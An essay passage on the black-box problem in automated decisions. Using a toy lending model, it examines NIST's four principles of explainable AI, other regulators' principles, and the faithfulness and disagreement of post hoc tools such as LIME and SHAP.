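# Can explanation principles solve the black box problem in automated decisions?

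## What is the black box dilemma?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or largely determines. Lenders use such systems to assess loan applications, employers to sort job candidates, and some courts to inform sentencing. Often the people affected cannot see why the system decided as it did. The system is then a "black box", an engineering term for a device whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot. The black box dilemma is the apparent choice between an accurate system that nobody can scrutinise and one that people can scrutinise but that may get more decisions wrong.

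The phrase "black box" both describes a system and criticizes it. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026), a paper about autobiographies that language models generate, separates the diagnosis (we do not know how the system works) from the political criticism (its opacity blocks public scrutiny). The criticism can apply even when the diagnosis does not, as when a bank knows exactly how its system works but keeps everyone else from checking it.

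### From data to decision

The legal definition of an automated decision is narrower than the everyday one. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is based solely on automated processing if no human is meaningfully involved, and it is significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on the person. In its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, uses the term "automated decision-making" only for decisions that meet both conditions. But a human can sign off a decision that a computer has in effect already made. The EU's Court of Justice considered such a case in 2023, involving SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders, who then decide whether to lend. As Verfassungsblog (2023) recounts, it was unclear whether a score could count as a decision.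 The court relied on the finding that lenders depend so heavily on the scores that a poor one almost always leads to refusal, and held that producing the score was itself an automated decision. This is why the definition above includes the words "makes or largely settles".

A typical automated decision involves data, a model, a score and a threshold. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses the example of a bank that has records of earlier applicants, such as their income, age and home address, and knows which of them repaid on time. A learning algorithm finds correlations between the records and the repayments. It produces a model, which is a rule that turns a new applicant's data into a score, in this case an estimate of the risk of lending to her. The bank then approves or refuses the loan by comparing the score with a threshold it has chosen. Developers choose the model's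 general form and the learning procedure, but the procedure usually sets the numbers inside the model to fit past cases. As a result, the model can exploit patterns nobody would have thought to look for, and its developers may be unable to say how it works.

A much smaller model will serve as the running example. A lender records two yes-or-no facts about each applicant. I is 1 if her income is adequate and 0 if not; D is 1 if her debt is low and 0 if it is high. The model estimates the chance that she will repay as

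score = 0.50 + 0.10 I + 0.10 D + 0.20 (I × D)

and the lender approves at 0.80 or more. Only four kinds of applicant are possible.

| Adequate income (I) | Low debt (D) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (0) | No (0) | 0.50 | Refuse |
| Yes (1) | No (0) | 0.60 | Refuse |
| No (0) | Yes (1) | 0.60 | Refuse |
| Yes (1) | Yes (1) | 0.90 | Approve |

An applicant with adequate income and high debt scores 0.60, and the lender refuses her. With low debt she would have scored 0.90 and got the loan. Low debt raises the score by 0.10 for a person without adequate income and by 0.30 for a person with it, because the last term of the formula, the product, adds something only when income is adequate and debt is low.

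A score of 0.60 means that 60 out of 100 people like this applicant would repay, if the estimate is right. It does not predict that she will default. The threshold of 0.80 reflects how much risk the lender will accept, and with a threshold of 0.60 the same model would have led to her approval. The score also depends on her file and not directly on her finances, so if the file is wrong about her debt, the model will still calculate a score from the wrong figure.

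The lender's model is small so that a reader can check every claim about it by hand. Real models have far more inputs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2019 survey of the field by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, describes deep neural networks as having hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, the numbers that learning adjusts. Instead of producing a score, a language model may write an assessment as text, or a software agent may carry out a series of decisions.

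### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque to a person who cannot find out or follow its reasons for an output. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on how machine learning algorithms "think" gives the most widely used account of the sources of opacity. She names secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and form of learned models.

The lender chooses to keep its formula secret, since it could print it on the refusal letter. Companies and public bodies usually defend such secrecy by saying that the formula is a trade secret or that applicants who knew it would game it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) examine both defences in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, and define gaming as strategic behaviour that wins people outcomes they do not merit. An applicant would be gaming the lender's model by hiding a debt, but not by paying it off. They accept that either worry can be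 genuine, but argue that decision-makers also have their own reasons for secrecy, since it can hide bias or poor work. They also argue that courts and regulators should not take the claims at face value.

Lack of skill is a different obstacle. Even if the lender published the formula, an applicant who cannot read algebra would be little better off unless someone explained it to her.

Even people with the right training and full access to a learned model may be unable to understand it because of its scale and form. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) traces this opacity to the size of the training data, the number of weights in the model and the number of connections among its parts. Developers can normally look up every number their model has learned, yet, as Zednik points out, they are often the first to ask for an explanation. The numbers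 interact, so no single one has a meaning by itself, and what a network has learned about the world may not correspond to any particular number in it. The lender's formula shows the same difficulty on a small scale, since the coefficient on low debt is 0.10, yet low debt would have raised this applicant's score by 0.30.

Cofone and Strandburg think that writers on the subject overstate this technical opacity, because a developer can disclose a good deal about even the models that are hardest to interpret, including their training data and main design choices. That seems right, but those facts describe the system in general, and an applicant may know them all and still not know why the lender refused her.

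### Opaque to whom?

Philosophers defined opacity before automated decisions became a public issue. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) discusses science done by computer, where nobody can check every step between the model and its output. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Humphreys leaves "epistemically relevant" fairly open, but Zednik takes it to cover any step or state that a person could cite to explain another step or the final output.

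The definition makes opacity a relation between a system and a person. The lender's model is opaque to the applicant, who has only a letter of refusal. It is less opaque to a clerk who can see the 0.60 and the threshold, and not at all opaque to the analyst who has the formula. The model may stop being opaque to the applicant if the analyst sends her the formula. Taken literally, the word "all" sets a severe standard, because a system would be as opaque to someone who had missed one relevant step as to someone who knew nothing. Beisbart, also writing about simulation, proposes instead that a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it hard to know and understand why its results arise.

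*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks knowledge. Opacity is *shallow* when the person affected does not know how the system reached its output but the institution could find out. In *standard*, or black box, opacity, the experts do not know either. Opacity is *deep* when even an expert with perfect knowledge of the present system could not answer the question. Müller's examples of deep opacity concern privacy, since nobody can say what a set of personal data might reveal once somebody combines it with other data or invents a new method of analysis. The refused applicant faces shallow opacity. If the lender had used a large neural network, she would probably face standard opacity, but her letter could look the same.

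Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity is not always relative in this way, because some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the observer's limitations. If so, training and assistance will not remove it. For a person facing a decision, how opaque the system is to her still matters most, because what she can do about the decision depends on what she, or someone acting for her, can find out.

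Müller adds that a person who asks why her credit card application failed wants a justification as well as a causal history of the output. She wants reasons that would make the refusal acceptable, and she may suspect that the real reasons would not. A complete record of the arithmetic would show what caused the refusal but could leave her without a justification.

### The dilemma as an argument

In the dilemma below, "accurate" means that the decisions themselves are right, so an accurate lender approves people who would repay and refuses people who would not.

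1. Decisions with serious effects on people should be as accurate as possible.
2. The people affected, or others acting for them, should be able to scrutinise those decisions, which means checking that they rest on correct facts and acceptable grounds.
3. The most accurate systems are opaque. (Disputed.)
4. Nobody can scrutinise a decision without an explanation of it. (Disputed.)
5. An opaque system comes with no explanation of its decisions.
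6. Therefore nobody can scrutinise the decisions of the most accurate systems, and whoever is responsible must give up some accuracy or some scrutiny.

A classic source for the claim that accuracy requires opacity is the statistician Leo Breiman (2001), who called it the "Occam dilemma". He compared single decision trees with random forests. A decision tree is a series of questions about a case that ends in a verdict, and anyone can follow it. A random forest combines the votes of many such trees, each grown with some randomness. On breast cancer data, the single tree misclassified 5.9% of cases and the forest 2.9%. On images of letters, the error rates were 12.4% and 3.4%. Breiman graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F and A+. The gap was not always large (25.3% against 24.2% on diabetes data), and beating a single tree does not prove that no readable model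 could match the forest's accuracy. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues still described a trade-off between performance and transparency in 2019, but other researchers deny that there is one in general.

Even if the claim is true, it applies only to opacity that comes from the scale and form of the model. The lender's formula is opaque to the applicant only because the lender withholds it, and publishing it would not reduce accuracy unless applicants could game it. This kind of dilemma therefore doesn't arise when secrecy is the only problem, though there is still a question about disclosure.

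Some scrutiny of automated decisions requires no explanation of any single decision, although Zednik reports the worry that opacity stops regulators from establishing whether a system treats data fairly and may stop people from using their legal rights. Cofone and Strandburg propose that decision-makers disclose how often their systems err, in which direction, and for which groups, and that a suspicious pattern should trigger a demand for more information. A regulator could check the lender this way without learning why one applicant scored 0.60. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, likewise concludes that we should try to make the people and institutions around a system worthy of trust, and not just the system. These measures would not tell the applicant whether her own file was correct, so how far they can replace an explanation depends on who is scrutinizing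 the decision.

### The proposed escape

Breiman thought it was a mistake to frame the problem as a choice between accuracy and interpretability. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works, and he illustrated this with records of 155 hepatitis patients. A random forest, a model too complex for anyone to read, predicted survival with 12.3% error, against 17.4% for logistic regression, a simpler method that doctors know how to interpret. To find out which variables the forest's predictions depended on, he scrambled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much worse the forest did. Two variables stood out. Neither was among the most important in the logistic regression, but a forest using either one alone had only 14.3% error.

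One proposed way out of the dilemma is to keep the opaque system and require explanations of its outputs. These explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has given its output, sometimes using only what the model returns for chosen inputs. Developers usually attach a second piece of software to do this. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for a person to read and follow to its output.

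*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the clearest statement of what to require. Under its four principles, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, the recipient should understand this explanation, the explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and the system should operate only within the limits of what it can reliably do. Under such a rule, the lender could replace its formula with a large neural network, gain whatever accuracy the network offers, and still send the applicant a letter giving high debt as the reason she was refused.

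The escape therefore accepts that the most accurate systems are opaque and that scrutiny requires an explanation. It rejects premise 5, that an opaque system has to go without one, and puts another in its place:

7. If an opaque system supplies an explanation of a decision, people can scrutinise that decision. (Disputed.)

The usefulness of an explanation then depends on what it covers and whether it is accurate. Breiman's scrambling test showed which variables mattered to the forest's predictions across all the patients, but the applicant is asking about the decision in her own case. NIST's first principle requires a system to supply reasons but, as Phillips and colleagues say, sets no standard for their quality. A letter that gave her postcode as the reason would satisfy the principle as well as one that gave her debt, even though the lender's model doesn't use postcodes.

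## What do the four NIST principles require, and what do they leave out?

NIST, a measurement institute, offered its four principles as a step towards measuring explanations. They are not law, so no lender has to follow them. They go back to early 2020, when *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics* (Phillips and Przybocki, 2020) proposed a version for face and voice recognition. NIST published a general draft for comment that August. It lists more than 50 responses, including ones from Google, Bank of America, the credit bureau TransUnion and individual researchers. The final report, NISTIR 8312, followed in September 2021.

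### Definitions and structure

Phillips and colleagues define three terms before stating the principles. The *output* of a system is the outcome it produces or the action it takes, such as approving or denying a loan application. The *process* is the design, procedures and workflow behind the system, including its documentation and information about the data its developers used. An *explanation* is any evidence, support or reasoning "related to" either the output or the process.

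This definition is very broad, as Phillips and colleagues intended. A fact can be "related to" a refusal without being a reason for it. An explanation may also concern only the process, so a leaflet on how the lender gathered its training data would count, even though approved and refused applicants would get the same leaflet.

In the diagram that accompanies the four principles, a system must first have an explanation, and the other three describe properties of that explanation. Two of the three fit this arrangement easily, since an explanation can be meaningful (the intended recipient understands it) or accurate (it correctly reflects how the system reached its output). Knowledge limits fits less well, because it concerns whether the system should answer at all. If the lender's model had learned only from salaried applicants, the lender could follow this principle by passing every self-employed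 applicant to a clerk, without explaining anything. Phillips and colleagues connect the principle to explanation by having the system declare its limits. In their example, a bird classifier shown a picture of an apple replies that it can find no bird, which is both an answer and an explanation.

IEEE (2020), the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, complained that the draft's principles were "at times overlapping, inconsistent, and ill-defined". It gave no examples with that remark, but how knowledge limits fits with the other principles would be a fair example.

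### How little the explanation principle demands

Phillips and colleagues state that a system can meet the explanation principle even if the explanation it supplies is not "correct, informative, or intelligible". In the earlier paper, Phillips and Przybocki imagine a customer who phones her bank, where a system compares her voice with a stored sample and returns "true" or "false". The system could supply a confidence score, a score for the quality of the recording, or a note that she has made too many attempts. It would therefore meet the principle even if it locked her out of her account and told her only that the match scored 0.41. Phillips and Przybocki conclude that meeting the principle in practice "should be straightforward".

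The wording became looser between 2020 and 2021. Phillips and Przybocki wanted evidence for each decision, and Hunton Privacy Blog's *NIST Publishes Proposed Principles for Explainable AI Systems* (2020) reports that the August draft required it for all outputs. Under the final text, a system "delivers or contains" evidence or reasons for "outputs and/or processes". Allowing "contains" is reasonable because an interpretable model contains its own explanation, and a company may store explanations for a later security audit without showing them to anyone at the time. But a lender could now satisfy the principle with internal records about its process that no applicant sees.

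The definitions also no longer require explanations to be useful. The 2020 paper called the second principle "interpretable" and required that users understand the explanation and be able to complete their tasks with it. The 2021 definition of "meaningful" still requires understanding but doesn't mention tasks. Phillips and colleagues do, however, tell developers to consider what the audience needs and whether the explanation is relevant to the question asked.

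### Four letters to one applicant

The lender from the previous section refused an applicant whose file showed adequate income and high debt. Her score was 0.60, below the threshold of 0.80. Any of the following letters to her would satisfy the explanation principle.

| What the lender sends | Does she understand it? | Is it accurate about the model? | What she learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your score was below the threshold." | Yes | Yes | Nothing about why the score was low |
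| "Your income is too low." | Yes | No, her file shows adequate income | Something false |
| The full formula, with the entries in her file | Only if she can follow the algebra | Yes | Everything the model did, if she can follow it |
| "Your recorded debt lowered your score from 0.90 to 0.60." | Yes | Yes | Which recorded fact made the difference |

The letter about income does the most harm. It might lead her to look for a better-paid job, even though the model already counts her income as adequate and a higher income would not raise her score.

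The letter about the threshold is a harder case for NIST. It gives her almost no information, but it is true and she can understand it, so it meets the literal definitions of both "meaningful" and "explanation accuracy". Phillips and colleagues write that those two principles cover whether an explanation is informative, but neither definition mentions it. The letter might still fail their advice about relevance if her question is why she scored 0.60.

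Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020), who work on software for explaining models, suggested a remedy in their comments on the draft. They wanted "meaningful" to include *sufficiency*, so that an explanation must be thorough enough to justify the model's prediction. Their proposed test was whether a person who has the explanation could arrive at the model's decision on her own. The threshold letter fails this test. Strictly speaking, the letter about debt also fails unless the lender adds that it approves applicants at 0.80. The final definition of "meaningful" does not require sufficiency.

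The letter about debt can also accurately explain a wrong decision. Suppose the applicant paid off her debt last year, but the lender's file is out of date, and she would have got the loan if the file were correct. The letter still correctly reports what the model did with the file it had. Phillips and Przybocki treat the accuracy of an explanation as independent of the accuracy of the decision, and they want the explanation of a wrong decision to show how the system arrived at it. Here, the explanation is useful because the words "recorded debt" tell the applicant which entry to dispute.

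A system can also make a correct decision but explain it inaccurately. In an example from the same paper, a system correctly identifies a car, and its explanation is that the object is the right size and has four wheels. That sounds sensible, but the system identified the car by matching it to a model of car in its training data.

The principles don't require the lender to check the file. Kwan, of San José State University, pointed out in his comments that they apply to a system's output and don't mention its input, although the truth of the output depends on the input. The refusal could also be wrong if her file is correct but she would have repaid. Most applicants like her would repay, even at a score of 0.60. She can't learn from an accurate account of the model's arithmetic whether she is one of them.

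### Should a false explanation count as an explanation?

Separating understanding from accuracy, as NIST does, has practical advantages. Researchers have to test understanding on people and accuracy on the model. The applicant knows whether she understands a letter, but she cannot tell from reading it whether it is true, since the false letter about her income is as clear as the true one about her debt. If a company gave its explanations a single score for quality, clear writing could raise the score even when the reasons were false.

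Several commenters on the draft nevertheless wanted a more demanding definition of explanation. Datta and colleagues included accuracy in the explanation principle itself. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2020), a digital rights group, asked NIST to state more explicitly that explanations necessarily address all four principles. It considers an accurate and clear account incomplete unless the account indicates whether the case fell within the system's knowledge limits. Rudin (2020), a computer scientist at Duke University who develops interpretable models, objected to some popular methods that build a simple model to imitate the opaque one and call the result an explanation. She calls these results "approximations". Her example is ProPublica's study of COMPAS, a system that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model, found that the approximation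 depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so it does not necessarily depend on the same variables as the approximation.

The choice of definition affects the argument about the dilemma, but neither definition removes the difficulty. Premise 7 of the previous section was that people can scrutinise an opaque system's decision if the system supplies an explanation of it. If "explanation" has NIST's meaning, the premise is false, because the letter about income is an explanation and would mislead anyone who relied on it. If false accounts do not count as explanations, the premise is much more plausible, but it is unclear whether a method attached to an opaque model ever supplies an explanation.

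NIST's usage seems better for analysis because it makes clear that someone has to check accuracy separately. It is worse for drafting rules, because a regulation that required only "an explanation" in NIST's sense would permit all four letters in the table and also a bare "0.60". Drafters may well leave out the other requirements. In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) reviewed policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK and found that many used coarse notions of what an explanation is and what it must do.

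### Meeting all four at once

NIST does not propose enforcing the explanation principle alone. Phillips and colleagues write that the principles "derive their strength when a system follows all four", and that an explanation must be both meaningful (people can understand it) and accurate to be useful. This is a fair answer to the complaint about empty statements if a system can satisfy the principles together.

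Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that the principles can conflict. A detailed explanation may be accurate but of little use to some audiences, while a short one that is easy to understand may leave out much of what the system did. Their example is the US weather service's alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which gives the reason to act in two words and omits why forecasters expect a tornado. By some measures it isn't very accurate, but it suits people who need to take shelter. The letter about debt is simplified in the same way, because it omits that the effect of debt on the score depends on income. An analyst looking for faults in the model would need that detail, though the applicant doesn't.

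The principles set no standard for how much an explanation may omit before it stops being accurate. Phillips and colleagues allow "flexibility" in how people measure accuracy and set no minimum. The Center for Democracy & Technology had asked NIST to discuss how developers should weigh accuracy against interpretability and whether there are practical thresholds for either. Microsoft (2020) doubted that universal measures were practical, given the variety of situations and audiences, and advised starting with who needs to understand the system and for what purpose. When NIST announced the draft, Phillips said, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability."

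The final report does not rank the principles either. Phillips and colleagues say that each one's importance depends on context, and they accept that a system's practical needs will influence how the principles are addressed "(or dismissed)". That concession weakens the claim that the principles work as a set. A lender could give accuracy little weight by saying that its needs call for short, reassuring letters.

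Companies may also be reluctant to give good explanations because doing so could expose their intellectual property. Phillips and colleagues warn that a single explanation may reveal little about a system, but that people could learn a company's secrets by combining several. The lender's model distinguishes only four kinds of applicant, so anyone could work out the whole formula from four letters, one to each kind and each stating the score. A larger model would take many more letters.

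### What lies outside the principles

The report does not cover whether the lender owes the applicant a letter. Phillips and colleagues recognise that some AI systems may not need explanations, and they address only systems that are intended or required to be explainable. Laws, contracts or company policies have to determine which systems those are. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in ITIF's *Comments to NIST on Explainable AI* (2020) that a system's accuracy and reliability probably matter more to users' trust than its explanations do.

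The principles also don't cover how people use a system once it is deployed. Phillips and colleagues hope that good explanations will help people appeal decisions, but none of the principles requires anyone to hear an appeal. A lender could satisfy all four and ignore every appeal it receives. IEEE argued that this emphasis was wrong because the real goal of explainable AI is to help people achieve their own goals. Designers should therefore find out what information a person needs to enforce a legal right, such as a right of appeal, it said.

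The principles also don't require a system's reasons to be good ones. The Center for Democracy & Technology gave the example of hiring software, which may score candidates on traits that happened to correlate with success in its training data. US law requires selection procedures to relate to the essential functions of the job, but an accurate explanation would only name the traits, not show that they meet this requirement. The software could also be operating well within its knowledge limits. Datta and colleagues similarly argued that a model that has learned human prejudices from plenty of data may be very confident in its outputs, so a test of confidence will not detect the bias. They wanted the knowledge limits principle to cover bias and fairness too.

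Finally, the principles don't favor a model people can read over an opaque model with a separate explanation tool. Rudin considered this the draft's fundamental problem. In her view, the draft presumed a black box and treated interpretable models as an afterthought. She also objected that it misreported her position, and she supplied a correction. The final report adopts much of her wording, including the point that people should not assume interpretability reduces accuracy, but the principles still allow either kind of model.

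NIST has not revised or replaced the report. In January 2023 it published a broader Risk Management Framework for AI, which refers to its earlier work on explanation. But Nannini and colleagues found that the framework gives only a coarse overview of the terms and sets no specific requirements for different users, and they judged that NIST had not carried over its earlier work consistently. NIST's web page on explainability, *AI Research* (2020), is no longer updated and still lists the 2021 report as the final version. In September 2026, NIST was inviting comments on a new framework for evaluating AI systems, and its programme page mentioned no new principles of explanation. The 2021 report is now noticeably dated in one respect, because Phillips and colleagues knew of no system then that could explain itself in a two-way conversation, and anyone can now ask a chatbot follow-up questions.

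### Other sets of principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, combines in one AI principle what NIST separates. *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* states that those responsible for a system should give easily understood information about the factors or logic that led to a decision, "where feasible and useful". The phrase "led to" implies that the information is accurate, but there is no separate requirement to check it. Unlike NIST, the OECD also wants people harmed by a decision to have the information they need to challenge it. It accepts that requiring explanations may make some systems less accurate, because developers might have to limit the variables to as many as people can follow.

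The philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed a principle of "explicability", which Robbins quotes as calling for "a factual, direct, and clear explanation" of how a system reaches its decisions. Neither a false letter nor an unreadable one could satisfy it. The European Commission's expert group on AI adopted the same term in 2019. According to Nannini and colleagues, the group's version includes understanding the system's purpose and the choices behind its design.

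In 2020, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute, published guidance that is closer to what the refused applicant needs. ICO's *The principles to follow* sets out its four principles, which are duties of the organisation rather than properties of an explanation: be transparent, be accountable, consider the context, and reflect on the system's impact. Transparency includes giving people "a truthful and meaningful explanation" at the right time. Accountability includes naming a capable human they can contact to query or contest a decision.

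ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types of explanation by subject. The lender's letter about debt is a *rationale* explanation, which gives the reasons for a decision. A *data* explanation would tell the applicant what information about her the lender used and where it came from, and a *responsibility* explanation would tell her whom to ask for a human review. With these three, she could find out that the debt entry is out of date and raise it with someone who has the power to correct it. The other three types cover fairness, safety and performance, and impact. ICO adds that organisations that attach a separate explanation tool to a complex model have to judge for themselves whether the tool is good enough to give accurate information about the model's logic.

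## Do post hoc explanations report what the model did?

Researchers usually use the term "faithfulness" for explanation accuracy, NIST's third principle. LIME and SHAP, two of the most common post hoc tools, are feature attribution methods, which give each input a number for how much it contributed to the output.

Suppose the lender has replaced its formula with a neural network that returns the same four scores. The applicant with adequate income and high debt still scores 0.60, and the lender runs a tool to find out why. A reader can check the tool's answer by hand because there are only four possible scores.

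### How LIME and SHAP work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's file and runs the opaque model on each. It then looks for a simple model, usually a linear one with few terms, that makes this sum as small as possible:

sum over all copies z of: weight(z) × (opaque model's score for z − simple model's score for z)²

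LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original file, and the user decides how quickly the weight falls as the copies become less similar. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. This can work because a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still be close to a straight line near one case. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that if the model is highly non-linear even there, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the explanation itself is also uncertain, because LIME draws its copies at random.

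SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. It starts from a *baseline*, which is the score the model gives before it has any of the applicant's own facts. It then puts her facts in one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. The change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The number for feature i, called its Shapley value, is

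φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only the Shapley value formula gives additive attributions with three properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the score and the baseline, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof assumes a given method for filling in missing features and does not determine which baseline to use.

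### One applicant, several explanations

If the baseline is a person with inadequate income and high debt, the score starts at 0.50. Using the applicant's income instead raises it to 0.60. Using her debt changes nothing, because the baseline person also has high debt. SHAP therefore gives income +0.10 and debt 0.

Another person has adequate income and low debt, and scores 0.90. Her income makes no difference this time, and her debt lowers the score to 0.60. SHAP gives income 0 and debt −0.30.

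Lundberg and Lee's own baseline is an average over the data. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 0.65. Including her income first raises the score to 0.75, and including her debt then lowers it to 0.60. In the other order, her debt lowers the score from 0.65 to 0.55, and her income then raises it to 0.60. The last row shows the average changes over the two orders.

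| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate income, high debt | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Adequate income, low debt | 0.90 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Average of all four kinds | 0.65 | +0.075 | −0.125 |

A LIME-style linear fit gives yet another answer. If all four possible files have equal weight, the coefficients are 0.20 for adequate income and 0.20 for low debt, so the two facts look equally important. If the file that differs from hers in both facts has almost no weight, the coefficients approach 0.10 for income and 0.30 for debt.

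Each of these answers is correct by its own definition. But a lender using the first baseline could truthfully write that her income raised her score and her debt had no effect on it, and she would not guess that paying off the debt would get her the loan. The second baseline produces the helpful letter about her recorded debt from the previous section. A good argument for using it is that she wants to know why the lender refused her when it approves other people, and this lender approves only one kind of applicant. But a larger model approves many kinds, and somebody has to choose which of them to compare her with. NIST's third principle does not help with that choice, and the applicant will not normally know that anyone made it.

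The explanation also depends on how the tool fills in missing facts. It can draw a missing debt figure from all applicants or only from those who share the facts already put in. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches agree only when the features are statistically independent. The second keeps the made-up files realistic, but it can assign a large number to a feature the model never uses. If people in some postcodes tend to have high debt, the tool could attribute part of an applicant's refusal to her postcode even though the model has no access to postcodes.

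### How often the tools disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often such differences occur in practice. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees considered two methods to disagree when they named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all of the interviewees said that the raw numbers from different methods are not comparable, so they did not treat differences in those numbers as disagreement.

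The researchers then compared six methods on models trained on four datasets. One model was a neural network that used seven facts about a defendant to predict the risk category COMPAS would assign. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these facts were negatively correlated for several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a 20-feature dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. Disagreement was severe for a model that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions of a photograph mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

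Some of this disagreement is probably harmless. On the defendant data, two methods that measure how sensitive the score is to a small change in each input agreed, as did two methods that measure something closer to each input's contribution to the score. Most of the conflicts were between the two pairs, as one would expect if they were measuring different things.

Users often treat conflicting explanations as rival answers to one question. Krishna and colleagues asked a second group how they dealt with such disagreement in their daily work. In the small sample of 14 who had encountered it, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method, five had no way of resolving it, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. When the researchers showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations, they often chose one because it fitted their intuitions better. This is a poor way to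 check a model, because if the model has learned something strange, the accurate explanation will be the less intuitive one.

### How researchers score faithfulness

One measure is *surrogate fidelity*, how closely the simple model reproduces the opaque model's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest computing it on LIME's altered copies and showing it to the user. But a high score can be misleading. The equal-weight linear fit above gives the four kinds of applicant 0.45, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.85. With a threshold of 0.80, it makes the same decision as the lender's model every time, so its fidelity to the decisions is perfect. Yet every score is off by 0.05, and it puts the effect of low debt on this applicant at 0.20 instead of the true 0.30. Phillips and colleagues note more generally that an explanation can mimic a model's predictions and still misrepresent the model.

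In a *deletion test*, the tester removes the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. If the explanation is faithful, removing these features should change the output more than removing others. With images, the tester blanks out the top pixels step by step. But the model may never have seen an image with holes in it, so the output may change because the image is odd rather than because those pixels were important. A variant called remove-and-retrain avoids this problem. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes how the tester removes the top pixels from the training images, trains new classifiers on what remains, and expects their accuracy to fall sharply. However, the new classifiers are different models from the one that needed explaining, and they may learn to rely on whatever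 is left.

In a deletion test, the tester must also choose a value to replace the deleted feature. Replacing the applicant's debt entry with "high" leaves her score at 0.60, which makes debt look irrelevant, but replacing it with "low" raises her score to 0.90. The test result therefore depends on the choice of replacement value, as does the explanation the test is supposed to check.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a less demanding requirement, that a saliency map should depend on what the model learned. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to the classifier. In the first test, they replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, until all the weights were random. In the second, they trained a classifier on images with shuffled labels, so that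 it could only memorise them. A map that meets the requirement should change greatly in both tests.

Plain gradient maps, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, passed, and so did GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using a classifier. People find such maps convincing because they expect a bird classifier to use the pixels along the bird's outline. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the real one, gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible in its map after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the map's values became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the randomisation began.

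An explanation tool used in lending would have a comparable fault if it gave high debt as the reason for refusals regardless of what the model had learned. Its letters would seem sensible because many refused applicants do have high debt. The sanity checks would catch this fault, but they would miss a tool whose explanations changed when the model changed and were still wrong.

All these tests are indirect because there is usually no ground truth, meaning no list of correct attributions to compare an explanation with. This is partly because nobody knows how the opaque model works. But even in the lender's case, where all four scores are known, debt has no single correct number until somebody specifies a comparison. Sarpong and Commey say this makes it "usually ill-posed" to ask which of two conflicting methods is right.

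### What the impossibility theorems prove

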